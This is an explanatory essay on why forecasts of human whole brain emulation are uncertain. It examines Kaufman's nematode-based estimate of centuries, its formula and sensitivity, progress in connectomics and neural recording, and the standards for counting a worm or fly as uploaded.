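# Forecasting human whole brain emulation: how estimates of centuries are reached and why they are unreliable

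## What whole brain emulation requires and what a forecast of it says

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Engineers would scan a brain in detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run that model so that it behaves essentially as the original did. Forecasts for the first human emulation range from a few decades to several centuries from now.

In 2011 the blogger Jeff Kaufman looked into attempts to model the nervous system of a worm one millimeter long. None had gotten very far, and Kaufman concluded in a post on the forum LessWrong that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away. A reader asked how anyone could arrive at such a number, when two hundred years earlier there were no computers at all. Kaufman answered with some arithmetic and then reworked the post for a personal blog. The new version, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*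 (2011), gives a figure of 250 years but concludes only that Kaufman doubts anyone will be uploaded this century. To judge either version, we need to know what event Kaufman was dating and what we can learn from a date for it.

### Emulation, simulation and upload

The usual definitions of simulation and emulation come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them, at some suitable level of description.

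A footnote in the roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t. The state changes in response to inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain's outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

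No model of a brain could pass even the first test for long if it were applied strictly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that three neurons are enough to produce chaos, so a tiny initial error would grow until the model diverged from the brain. Because real brains work despite being noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behavior would then be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain might have behaved.

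*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn to imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

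Both definitions leave the level of detail open, which matters a good deal for dates because a forecaster who expects to need individual molecules is dating a harder project. Nobody knows whether a faithful model can stop at neurons and their connections or must also include hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or individual molecules. Definitions of "whole" also vary. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets the threshold at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. According to the website, a minimal emulation also needs an accurate map of the connections, a diversity of cell types, and a time resolution fine enough for individual nerve impulses.

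"Uploading" is the popular name for whole brain emulation in general. In the narrower sense that matters for forecasts, an upload is an emulation of one particular animal or person, including what that individual has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom call the human case "person emulation." A model of a generic worm, built from measurements of hundreds of worms, could be an emulation without being an upload.

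### Three capabilities

Zanichelli and colleagues divide whole brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model in a body and an environment.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Electrodes can pick up spikes, the brief electrical impulses by which most neurons signal, with millisecond precision, but only from the hundreds or few thousand cells near the probe. Optical methods cover many more cells. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows as calcium flows into the cell after a spike, and film the glow. Calcium changes too slowly to show single spikes in many kinds of neuron, so some groups now use proteins that respond to voltage directly. Experimenters can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and record how other neurons respond. Modelers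 use some of the data from all these methods to set the model's parameters and hold back the rest to test its predictions.

Mapping requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others.

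For the third capability, modelers describe each neuron with equations. They often use a simple model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds incoming signals to a total that decays over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models track the separate ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modelers may add rules for plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections with experience. They then attach the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs move the body and signals from the body's senses feed back into it. Without this loop, they can compare the model's neural activity with the animal's, but not its behavior.

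### Why a wiring map is not enough

No one has emulated the nematode *C. elegans*, even though its connectome was published in 1986, which suggests that mapping the connectome is not the hard part. The worm has only 302 neurons, all of them named, and their layout varies little from one worm to another. It is also transparent and cheap to keep. White and colleagues spent some fifteen years mapping its wiring, partly by tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next) and 600 gap junctions, which join cells electrically. An ordinary home computer can easily run a model of that size.

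David Dalrymple, who was trying to emulate the worm at MIT in 2011, explained the difficulty to Kaufman by comparing a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the components. An engineer could see from the diagram that two points are connected, but not whether a resistor or a transistor sits between them.

The most basic information missing from a nervous system's wiring diagram is the synaptic weight. Kaufman's post explains that a neuron that fires can excite or inhibit the next one by a variable amount, and that a single number can represent this effect. The number's sign is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, and its size gives the strength. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told Kaufman that even the sign was unknown for many of the worm's synapses. If 20 connections have unknown signs, 2^20, or about a million, different circuits fit the same wiring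 diagram, even ignoring differences in strength.

Later measurements make the problem look worse than Dalrymple's comparison suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often spread differently than expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, takes the history of research on the worm as proof that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information to simulate a brain.

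Work on the fruit fly complicates this. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome, predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and one fitted number that scaled the strength of every synapse. The model agreed with experiment on 91% of 164 predictions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the predictions mostly concerned two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming. The information about which neurons excite and which inhibit also came from a separate source. The result therefore suggests that a connectome can predict a lot about a fly's brain when combined with that information, but not that it can do so alone.

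### From the worm to the human

The human brain has roughly 285 million times as many neurons as the worm. The number grows by a factor of about 460 from worm to fly, 500 from fly to mouse, and 1,200 from mouse to human. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the worm's neuron count, which is the usual 302 instead of their 300.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
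|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Entire nervous system, in several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain imaged; reconstruction under way in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Entire brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³ of cortex |

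Mapping has moved fastest. The 2025 survey already listed finished maps of a female fly's brain and a male's entire central nervous system. In June 2026, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026), a team led from Harvard and Princeton published an adult fly's brain and nerve cord as one connected diagram. Berg, Beckett and colleagues formally published the male map that September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). It covers more than 166,000 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far. The human sample covers only about 0.00007% of a brain, and at the time of the survey people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

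Recording neural activity is further behind. As of 2025, no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single cells and single spikes. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. They typically used calcium imaging at 1 to 30 frames per second, which is too slow to follow individual spikes.

*Neurons in Action*, a 2014 news story by Akst, seems to contradict this, since it reported that researchers had imaged all 302 of the worm's neurons simultaneously. Zanichelli and colleagues class that kind of work as proof of concept, and they find no large dataset that covers 90% of the worm's neurons. The most likely explanation is that filming the whole animal at once is much easier than extracting a separate, identifiable signal for every cell.

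The best newer result, from August 2026, is Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (2026). They built a microscope that scans about 85% of the larva's brain volume 200.8 times a second, or about once every five milliseconds, and used it to film voltage instead of calcium. From each of four fish they kept usable signals from between 12,935 and 19,039 cells, at best a quarter of the estimated 78,000 neurons. The shortfall was partly biological. The researchers had hoped that the glowing protein would end up in every neuron, but only about a quarter gave acceptable signals, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain*. Imaging is now fast enough for a small transparent fish held still in gel, but it still misses most of the neurons. No animal's brain has yet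 been recorded whole at the level of single neurons and single spikes.

The size of a brain simulation is a poor guide to progress. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, the full human number, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. Its connections came from brain scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimeters on a side, so it reproduces almost none of any real person's wiring. The more faithful models are of small animals, and they are still partial. In March 2026, for instance, the company Eon Systems put a model fly brain in a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it cannot form a memory.

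Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping a brain's structure to remain easier than recording its activity, even as equipment improves. A laboratory can slice and image dead tissue for years, on as many microscopes as it can afford, so mapping a mammal's brain is expensive but faces no fundamental obstacle. A living brain has to be recorded while it works, through whatever tissue is in the way, and they consider complete recording of a human brain out of reach of current or near-future technology. A human emulation would then depend on inferring how neurons behave from how they look and what molecules they contain. Nobody can yet do that reliably, but researchers hope to learn how from worms, fish and flies, in which they can measure both structure and activity. Forecasters therefore have to account for a scientific problem of unknown difficulty as well as a great deal of scaling up.

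### What a date can mean

A forecast of "hundreds of years" could mean the date the forecaster finds most likely, the average of all the dates that seem possible, or the date at which success becomes more likely than failure. These can be centuries apart. A range without a probability is only slightly better. For example, the McGovern Institute's article relays an estimate that a complete map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, but a reader can't tell how surprised the researchers would be if it took 25.

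A median date is more definite. It is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A full distribution gives a probability for every date. Sandberg (2014) produced one in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* by running a simple model of the field's progress many times with varying assumptions. The distribution, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, gives a 10% chance of human emulation by 2040, 25% by 2047, 50% by 2059 and 75% by 2074.

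Those numbers are conditional on emulation arriving at some point. To remove the condition, one multiplies the probability of arrival by a given date by the probability that emulation ever arrives. Someone who accepts Sandberg's curve but gives emulation an 80% chance of ever happening should put the chance by 2059 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Someone who gives it a 45% chance has no median date, because the total never reaches 50%. Two people can therefore accept the same curve while one gives a median date of 2059 and the other thinks emulation will probably never happen.

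Kaufman's estimate also had conditions, though looser ones. Kaufman allowed that progress might speed up if people found ways to amplify intelligence, or stop if cheap fossil fuels ran out.

Even a clearly labeled median says little about the near term. Suppose a forecaster's median is 300 years, and suppose the breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year in which it hasn't come already. The chance that it arrives within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/300). For t = 100 this is about 21%, and for t = 50 it is still 11%. (On the same assumptions the average wait is about 433 years, and the single most likely year is the first.)

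Even with the median fixed at 300 years, the chance of emulation within a century depends heavily on how unsure the forecaster is. The figures here assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an error by a factor of two is equally likely in either direction. If the forecaster is about two-thirds confident that the wait will be between 200 and 450 years, the chance of success within a century is 0.3%. If the two-thirds range is 100 to 900 years, the chance is 16%. If it is 30 to 3,000 years, which may better reflect the uncertainty about a technology that depends on unsolved science, the chance is 32%. All three forecasters would say "about 300 years" if asked for a number, but the last gives emulation within a century roughly a hundred times the chance that the first does.

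Kaufman warned of "huge uncertainties" but gave no range. If we treat the blog's 250 years as a median and read the warning as a factor of three either way, the chance of a human upload by the end of 2100 is about 17%. Kaufman could consistently hold that view and still doubt that anyone would be uploaded this century.

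## How the nematode produced an estimate of 250 to 350 years

Kaufman estimated how long it would take to emulate the worm, then scaled that up to humans. The first version of the calculation is in a comment under the LessWrong post. Researchers had had the worm's wiring diagram for 25 years without producing an emulation, and Kaufman guessed that they would need another ten. Emulating a person seemed to require perhaps a hundred times as much discovery and innovation, which would take 3,500 years at the same pace. But Kaufman expected early successes to attract more researchers, maybe enough to speed up the work tenfold, which would reduce the estimate to about 350 years.

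As a formula, this is

T = (k/b)(e + r)

Here T is the number of years until human emulation, e is the time researchers have already spent on the worm, and r is the time they still need. The difficulty ratio k is how many times more discovery the human task needs than the worm task, and b is the speed-up from extra researchers. The comment has e = 25, r = 10, k = 100 and b = 10.

The blog version, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, changes only e, to 15, which lowers T to 250. Fifteen years is roughly the time since the first projects to simulate the whole animal, while 25 is the time since the connectome appeared. Kaufman concedes in a footnote that the longer figure might be the right one. The two estimates were made days apart, with no new knowledge about brains, and differ by a century because they count from different starting dates.

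The formula is also slightly imprecise about timing. Kaufman told a critic that finishing the worm would complete only about 1% of the work of developing the right methods, and the speed-up is supposed to come after that. Strictly, then, the worm takes 10 more years and the other 99% of the work takes 99 × 35 / 10, or 346.5 years, for a total of 356.5 years. The correction is trivial here, but it matters when k is small.

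### What the estimate leaves out

Kaufman's T covers only the work of discovering how neurons behave and how to model them. The blog post leaves out improvements in scanning and computing because they "seem to be moving along quickly on their own."

This has held up fairly well for scanning. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, because a gel swells the tissue for easier imaging, colored protein labels mark individual neurons, and AI software traces them.

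Kaufman was less consistent about computing. In another footnote to the same post, Kaufman calculated that a human emulation would need computers about a million times faster than the best of 2011. Reaching that speed would take twenty doublings, or thirty years if speed doubled every eighteen months, and Kaufman doubted that the trend would last that long. In the follow-up post, *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), Kaufman thought that slower progress in chips had made the prospects for emulation "substantially worse."

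Whether a forecast can leave out computing depends on how long discovery takes. If the two advance in parallel, emulation has to wait for the slower one. Progress in computing would have to slow to one doubling every 12.5 years to take as long as the 250 years Kaufman allowed for discovery. But if discovery takes only 30 years, computing could easily take longer, and a forecast would have to include it.

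### Is the worm a small version of the problem?

Multiplying the worm's 35 years to get a human estimate assumes that emulating a worm and emulating a human are the same kind of work, which Hayworth, the neuroscientist Kaufman consulted, doubted. Researchers had good models of how the retina functions, and for some of its cells they could tell from anatomy whether a synapse excites or inhibits. They had very little such physiological data for the worm. Hayworth therefore thought that a well-mapped piece of mammalian brain might be far easier to emulate than the worm, despite the worm's small size. If so, slow progress on the worm is weak evidence of how long a mammalian brain would take.

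Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, an open-source worm simulation project, disagreed. The retina had no connectome in 2011, and biologists were still debating which cell types it contains, whereas every neuron in the worm has a name. Calcium imaging was also far easier in worms. Researchers could make a mutant worm right away by changing its food, while a mutant mouse took months. A modeler also needs to control a system's inputs and measure its outputs, which is much harder for a patch of mammalian brain than for a whole worm.

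Larson made a good case for starting with the worm, but also pointed out that methods for telling whether its synapses are excitatory or inhibitory already existed, and that government funders had little interest in paying to apply them. That is a problem for Kaufman's e, because some of the 25 years reflect neglect rather than difficulty. Kaufman had found only sixteen researchers who seemed to have worked on emulating the worm since 1986, in groups that tried for a while and moved on. One of the three main projects never published a paper on its simulation, and Kaufman couldn't tell whether it had ever received funding.

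Emulating the worm also poses problems that emulating a human wouldn't, such as tracking a coiling body. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. The best recordings of a freely moving worm cover less than a third of its neurons. In mice, by contrast, researchers can record up to a million neurons at once, though only within a small region. If half of the worm's 35 years went into worm-specific problems, only 17.5 years would be relevant to humans, and Kaufman's 350 years would become 175.

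### A hundred times harder

The difficulty ratio of 100 compares how much people have to find out, not the sizes of the brains. Kaufman knew that the human brain was far more than a hundred times as large as the worm's. Once people understand one neuron of a given type, a million more of the same type may add expense but little new science.

When orthonormal, another LessWrong user, asked for evidence, Kaufman gave five reasons why methods developed for the worm would be "dramatically insufficient" for people:

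- Worms are transparent.
- They are thin, so chemicals can reach all of their cells at once.
- They have few enough inputs and outputs for researchers to characterize completely.
- Their neural structure doesn't change while it is running.
- They learn, but not very much.

Kaufman admitted that this was not strong evidence and asked for a better estimate. The reasons show that k is greater than 1, but none of them supports choosing 100 over 10 or 1,000.

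Later experience supports part of the list. Recording techniques do not transfer easily between species, according to Schons, and each organism often requires its own breakthroughs. Researchers lack the genetic tools to make neurons glow in some animals. Other animals won't tolerate being held still under a microscope, or have neurons too deep for light to reach. Methods for mapping wiring transfer much better, because slicing, imaging and reconstructing work much the same way for any brain.

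The worm's transparency would matter less if researchers could infer what human neurons do from preserved tissue instead of recording their activity. But they would need to check that rules learned from transparent animals hold for human cells, and Kaufman's points about inputs, changing structure and learning would still apply.

Orthonormal's deeper objection was that most of the difficulty probably lies in the complexity of individual cells, which do many things that affect their firing and that nobody yet understands. A worm's neurons pose this problem as much as a human's do. If cells are the main obstacle, researchers will emulate a worm only when they are already close to emulating larger brains, whereas if the main obstacle is complicated wiring, larger brains should take much longer than the worm.

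The value of k depends heavily on how much work the two emulations share. As an invented example, suppose emulating the worm takes 1 unit of work of its own, emulating a human takes 100, and both first require the same understanding of cells. If that understanding takes no work, k is 100. If it takes 10 units, k is 110/11, or 10. If it takes 100 units, k is 200/101, or about 2.

A low k doesn't necessarily bring human emulation closer, though, because the worm also has to wait for the cell biology. Suppose k is 2 and the worm needs another 100 years. With Kaufman's tenfold speed-up, the formula gives (2/10)(25 + 100), or 25 years, so human emulation would arrive 75 years before the worm's. Under the stricter accounting, it would arrive about 12 years after the worm's, or roughly 112 years from the start. Someone persuaded by orthonormal should therefore lower k and raise r together.

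Work on flies suggests that both were partly right. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay responding to Eon Systems' virtual fly, predicts years of experiments in which researchers guide a glass electrode into single neurons to learn how each cell type turns inputs into outputs. This supports orthonormal's view that cells are a major obstacle. But the fly's brain has thousands of cell types, while the worm, with 302 neurons, can have at most 302. If researchers have to measure each type separately, this part of the work grows at least about sevenfold from worm to fly, while the number of neurons grows about 460-fold. So some of the work on cells doesn't carry over from one species to another, but it probably grows much more slowly than the number of neurons.

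### Ten times faster

Kaufman gave a reason to expect a speed-up but did not justify its size. The field does have room to grow. Schons counts a few hundred researchers worldwide, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that everyone focused specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room. The same summary puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, about 1% of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health, so even a tenfold increase would bring it to only about a tenth of that budget.

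A participant in a 2021 LessWrong discussion, *Whole brain emulation no progress on C. elgans after 10 years*, thought any extrapolation from worm emulation was nearly meaningless because only a few small teams work on it, while profitable research, such as improving silicon chips, gets hundreds of billions of dollars. The participant compared Kaufman's forecast to predicting in 1860 how long New York's subway tunnels would be in 1940, before the heavy industry needed to dig them existed. If investment on that scale sped up research a hundredfold, Kaufman's 350 years would shrink to 3.5.

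But a hundred times the funding is unlikely to make research a hundred times faster. Some experiments depend on the results of others, and researchers in large fields often duplicate each other's work. If speed grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, Kaufman's tenfold speed-up would require a hundred times as many people, or tens of thousands instead of a few hundred.

It is also unclear whether uploading a worm would attract investors. The same participant guessed that it would cost tens of millions of dollars and earn almost nothing, and expected large investment only after someone had shown that the technique works on a small piece of human brain tissue. If so, most of the speed-up would come later than Kaufman assumed. Without any speed-up, Kaufman's inputs give an estimate of 3,500 years.

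### Steady progress and the human genome

Kaufman's multiplication also assumes that progress is proportional to effort, so if 1% of the work takes 35 years, the rest takes 99 times as long at the same level of effort. Orthonormal objected that anyone who reasons this way must have been very surprised by the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Most of the real work there seemed to have gone into developing methods, after which the sequencing went quickly.

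The Human Genome Project did most of its sequencing in its last few years. It began in 1990, and its first large pilot projects for sequencing human DNA began in 1996. By March 1999 its laboratories had finished 260 million bases to a high standard, close to 10% of the genome, according to *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The share of the genome covered by at least a rough draft then rose from about 10% to more than 90% in about fifteen months. The Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* reported in May 2000 that 85% of the sequence had been assembled and about 20% finished. The project ended in April 2003 with a finished sequence of about 99% of the gene-containing regions (NHGRI 2003).

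Suppose a forecaster in March 1999 had assumed the project would continue at its average pace. The project had finished about 10% of the genome in eight and a half years, so the whole genome would take 85 years and be done around 2075. Counting from the pilot projects instead would have given 2026. The choice of starting date moves this forecast by half a century, much as it moved Kaufman's, and both dates are decades too late.

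People inside the project made better forecasts because they could see their methods improving. Its leaders revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because of unexpected progress, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*. By 1999 sequencing cost 20 to 30 cents a base, and they moved the target for the draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. Laboratories had automated sample preparation and adopted better fluorescent dyes and new software that scored the reliability of each base. The March 1999 announcement also came with $81.6 million in new American grants and about $77 million from the Wellcome Trust for the Sanger Centre's next twelve months. The steep part of the curve therefore reflects a jump in effort, which Kaufman had allowed for with b, as well as better methods.

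The comparison may not apply well to brains. A laboratory that could sequence the first tenth of the genome could sequence most of the rest by the same process. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) calls the genome's complexity linear for this reason and contrasts it with problems in which each gain is much harder than the one before. Its example is speech recognition, where returns were diminishing at the time. Speech recognition later improved enormously with different methods, so the example now also shows that a plateau can be a poor guide to future progress.

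Kaufman replied to orthonormal that the 1% already referred to methods. Finishing the worm emulation would leave 99% of the methods still to develop, whereas the genome's sequencers had most of their methods by 1999. The argument about steady progress therefore depends on k. The genome is a poor guide unless worm methods carry over to humans as well as sequencing methods carried over from one stretch of DNA to the next. If they do, the remaining work is mostly a matter of scale and money.

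The 2021 participant also argued that progress toward emulation would be more sudden than gradual. For example, a decade without any sequenced genes, from 1920 to 1930, would not have helped anyone predict when scientists would sequence the human genome. The participant also cited rockets that land on their tails. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, and a similar guidance system could arguably have landed a rocket at about that time, but SpaceX did not land a rocket after launching a payload until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a landing by 1980 and failed, its failure would not have been a reason to expect a wait of centuries.

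These examples are good reasons not to infer a rate of progress from a period without visible progress. They are less help in predicting dates, as the participant admitted, because such a period looks the same whether the breakthrough is ten years away or three hundred. The participant also chose technologies that eventually worked. Some technologies never do, and a long wait without success should make a forecaster somewhat less confident that success is near.

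### How far the answer moves

The formula is simple enough that we can see how each input affects the result. Only the ratio of k to b matters, along with the total time for the worm. With that total fixed at the comment's 35 years, the results in years are:

| Difficulty ratio (k) | No speed-up (b = 1) | Tenfold speed-up (b = 10) | Hundredfold speed-up (b = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 35 | 3.5 |
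| 100 | 3,500 | 350 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 3,500 | 350 |

The smallest result is impossible under Kaufman's own assumptions, because emulating the worm alone would take another ten years. The other results range from less than a working lifetime to several times the length of recorded history. Kaufman offered no evidence that rules out k = 10 or k = 1,000.

Every extra year the worm takes adds ten years to the human forecast, because k/b is 10. In 2026 the connectome is 40 years old. If researchers still need another ten years, the formula gives 10 × (40 + 10), or 500 years. That moves the predicted date from 2361, as calculated fifteen years ago, to 2526. Counting from the blog's later starting date gives 400 years. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* likewise dates the attempts to simulate the worm to more than 25 years ago, rather than to the publication of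 its wiring.

In the 2021 discussion, Kaufman noted that the worm upload expected for about that year was nowhere near on track, and wrote that a total of more than 40 years for the worm would be a reason to push back the date for humans. This is a far less steep adjustment than the formula's, which adds ten years to the human estimate for each year the worm is delayed. Adding that much is hard to defend when so few people were working on the worm.

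To see what the "very wide error bars" Kaufman mentioned in the comment might mean, we can assume that k and b could each be off by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and that the two errors are independent. The factor of three is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how uncertain these inputs are. The standard deviation of the logarithm of T is then √2 × ln 3, or about 1.55. The median stays at 350 years, but the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 48 to 2,560 years, and the chance of human emulation within a century is about 21%. The average is about 1,170 years because a few very long waits raise it.

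The errors are probably correlated. If the problem is harder than expected, fewer people may want to work on it, so a high k would tend to go with a low b. With a correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms, the 80% range widens to about 31 to 4,010 years, and the chance of emulation within a century rises to 26%.

Uncertainty about when the worm will be emulated matters much less. If r is between about 3 and 30 years, T is between roughly 280 and 550 years. Kaufman's forecast for the worm was badly wrong, but even a perfect one would have left nearly all the uncertainty about humans.

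### From "hundreds of years" to "not in this century"

Kaufman was right to switch to the weaker claim in the blog post. If we use the comment's inputs and the illustrative spreads above, and assume the errors are independent, the chance that the wait falls between 200 and 1,000 years is only about 39%, so "probably hundreds of years" would be wrong even if the formula were right. The chance that no one uploads a human by the end of 2100 is about 81% with the comment's inputs and about 75% with the blog post's.

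These percentages have all the weaknesses of the formula. They also depend on a median that is based mostly on k = 100, a value Kaufman supported with five plausible reasons but no measurement. A forecaster who agrees with orthonormal about cells, or thinks funding could grow a hundredfold, can use the same equation and expect human emulation this century.

Still, showing the arithmetic improved the discussion. One commenter had suggested that a figure like "hundreds of years" is more an attitude than a prediction, and while Kaufman gave only the figure, there was little else to say about it. Once he gave his inputs, orthonormal could object to the difficulty ratio, and Kaufman could list reasons for it and admit that they were weak. Better evidence about how much of the work on worms and flies carries over to mammals would now change the estimate in a way both could check.

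## What would count as an uploaded worm or fly, and what has been achieved

Kaufman's formula depends on when researchers emulate the worm. In December 2014 the website Science Alert reported that an international team had uploaded a worm. If that was right, emulating the worm took 28 years from the publication of its connectome, and the formula gives 280 years for a human. If nobody has uploaded a worm yet, the formula gives at least 400. People have made similar claims about flies, most prominently in March 2026, when the head of Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded one. A forecaster has to decide what counts as an upload before using either claim.

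### Kaufman's test

In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, a response to the Science Alert story, Kaufman proposed an experiment. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to a stimulus, then scan and simulate both groups. Kaufman would consider it good progress if the simulated worms responded as the physical ones had, but also wanted to see them learn in a similar way.

The test relies on the fact that worms can learn, for example, to seek out a temperature they associate with food. Kaufman reasoned that since worms don't grow new neurons or connections to do this, they must be changing the strengths of existing connections. A generic worm model would respond the same way whichever worm it was supposed to represent, so it would be right about only one of the two groups. To do better, researchers would have to find what training had changed in each animal.

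A model that guessed at random would match at least 15 of 20 worms about 2% of the time, so 15 matches would be fairly good evidence that the scans had captured something. The modelers shouldn't know which group each worm came from, or they could adjust a model until it gave the right answer. If the scan includes recordings of the living worm, the recordings shouldn't show its response to the trained stimulus, because a model could just copy it.

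Passing the first half of the test would still leave doubt about whether the worm had been uploaded. If the training works mainly by changing the amount of one receptor in one neuron, a team that knew this could measure the receptor, set one number in a generic model, and pass. That would be an achievement, but the team would have read one memory rather than uploaded a worm. Requiring the model to learn makes this shortcut harder, and testing several unrelated memories at once would too.

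The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston sets a stricter standard in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. An uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, respond to new situations as the original would have, and keep going indefinitely. Neuroscientists who examined it should also find realistic brain activity. This is a good definition of an upload, but no experiment of finite length could confirm it. Kaufman's test is more useful for resolving forecasts because a laboratory could complete it.

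### Weaker standards

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by how the model is built, not by what it can do. According to their website, its neurons can be as simple as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The standard doesn't require learning, so a model could meet it and still be unable to pass the second half of Kaufman's test. They intend the standard only as a minimum and measure accuracy separately. The standard also requires a model to run at the timescale of nerve impulses, which suits the worm poorly because researchers think only a few of its neurons fire impulses.

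The essay in Asterisk proposes a standard based on behavior. A simulated worm on a simulated agar plate should act as a real worm would on a real one, react the same way to a poke or a light, and keep doing so without accumulating errors. If the standard required matching every nerve signal, chaos would soon make any model diverge from the real worm. Behaving like a typical worm is achievable, but a generic simulation could do that without being an upload of any particular animal.

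Many published models have faced only narrower tests, such as predicting neural activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with data at the same rate. But Simeon and colleagues did not try to reproduce the cells' biophysics, so even with perfect predictions the networks would be a simulation and not an emulation.

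Lifelike movement is the easiest test to appreciate in a video, and it lies behind both the 2014 and the 2026 announcements.

### Worm models from 1997 to 2014

The first attempts to simulate the whole worm mostly ended early. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned around 1997 to model the body, every neuron, every synapse and all of the senses, but published only pieces. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Tokyo released an initial report around 1998 and nothing more. Also at Oregon, Ferree, Marcotte and Lockery trained networks to steer a model worm through simulated chemicals, and the model used strategies similar to those of real worms.

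Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake at Hiroshima University got further in about 2004. In *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans*, they gave a virtual worm a circuit for responding to gentle touch. They did not know the strengths of the connections, so they used a genetic algorithm to find them, which tries many sets of values, keeps and recombines the best ones, and repeats. The resulting worm backed away when touched on the head, as a real worm does. But many sets of values could produce that response, and nothing in the algorithm favored the set that real worms have.

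OpenWorm, which began in 2011, tried to include much more biology, from the ion channels in each cell to the movement of the body. Its modelers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated the rest from similar channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but receive no sensory feedback from it. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a chemical trail or learn.

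The "uploaded" worm of 2014 was a Lego robot that ran a program based on the worm's connectome. Its creator, Busbice, seemed to have set every connection to +1 or −1, and Kaufman guessed that the signs came from whatever had worked in the Hiroshima model. A commenter on Kaufman's post added that the robot's neurons fired when their input crossed a threshold, whereas real worm neurons mostly give graded responses. The commenter thought Busbice was lucky to get even simple behavior from the robot.

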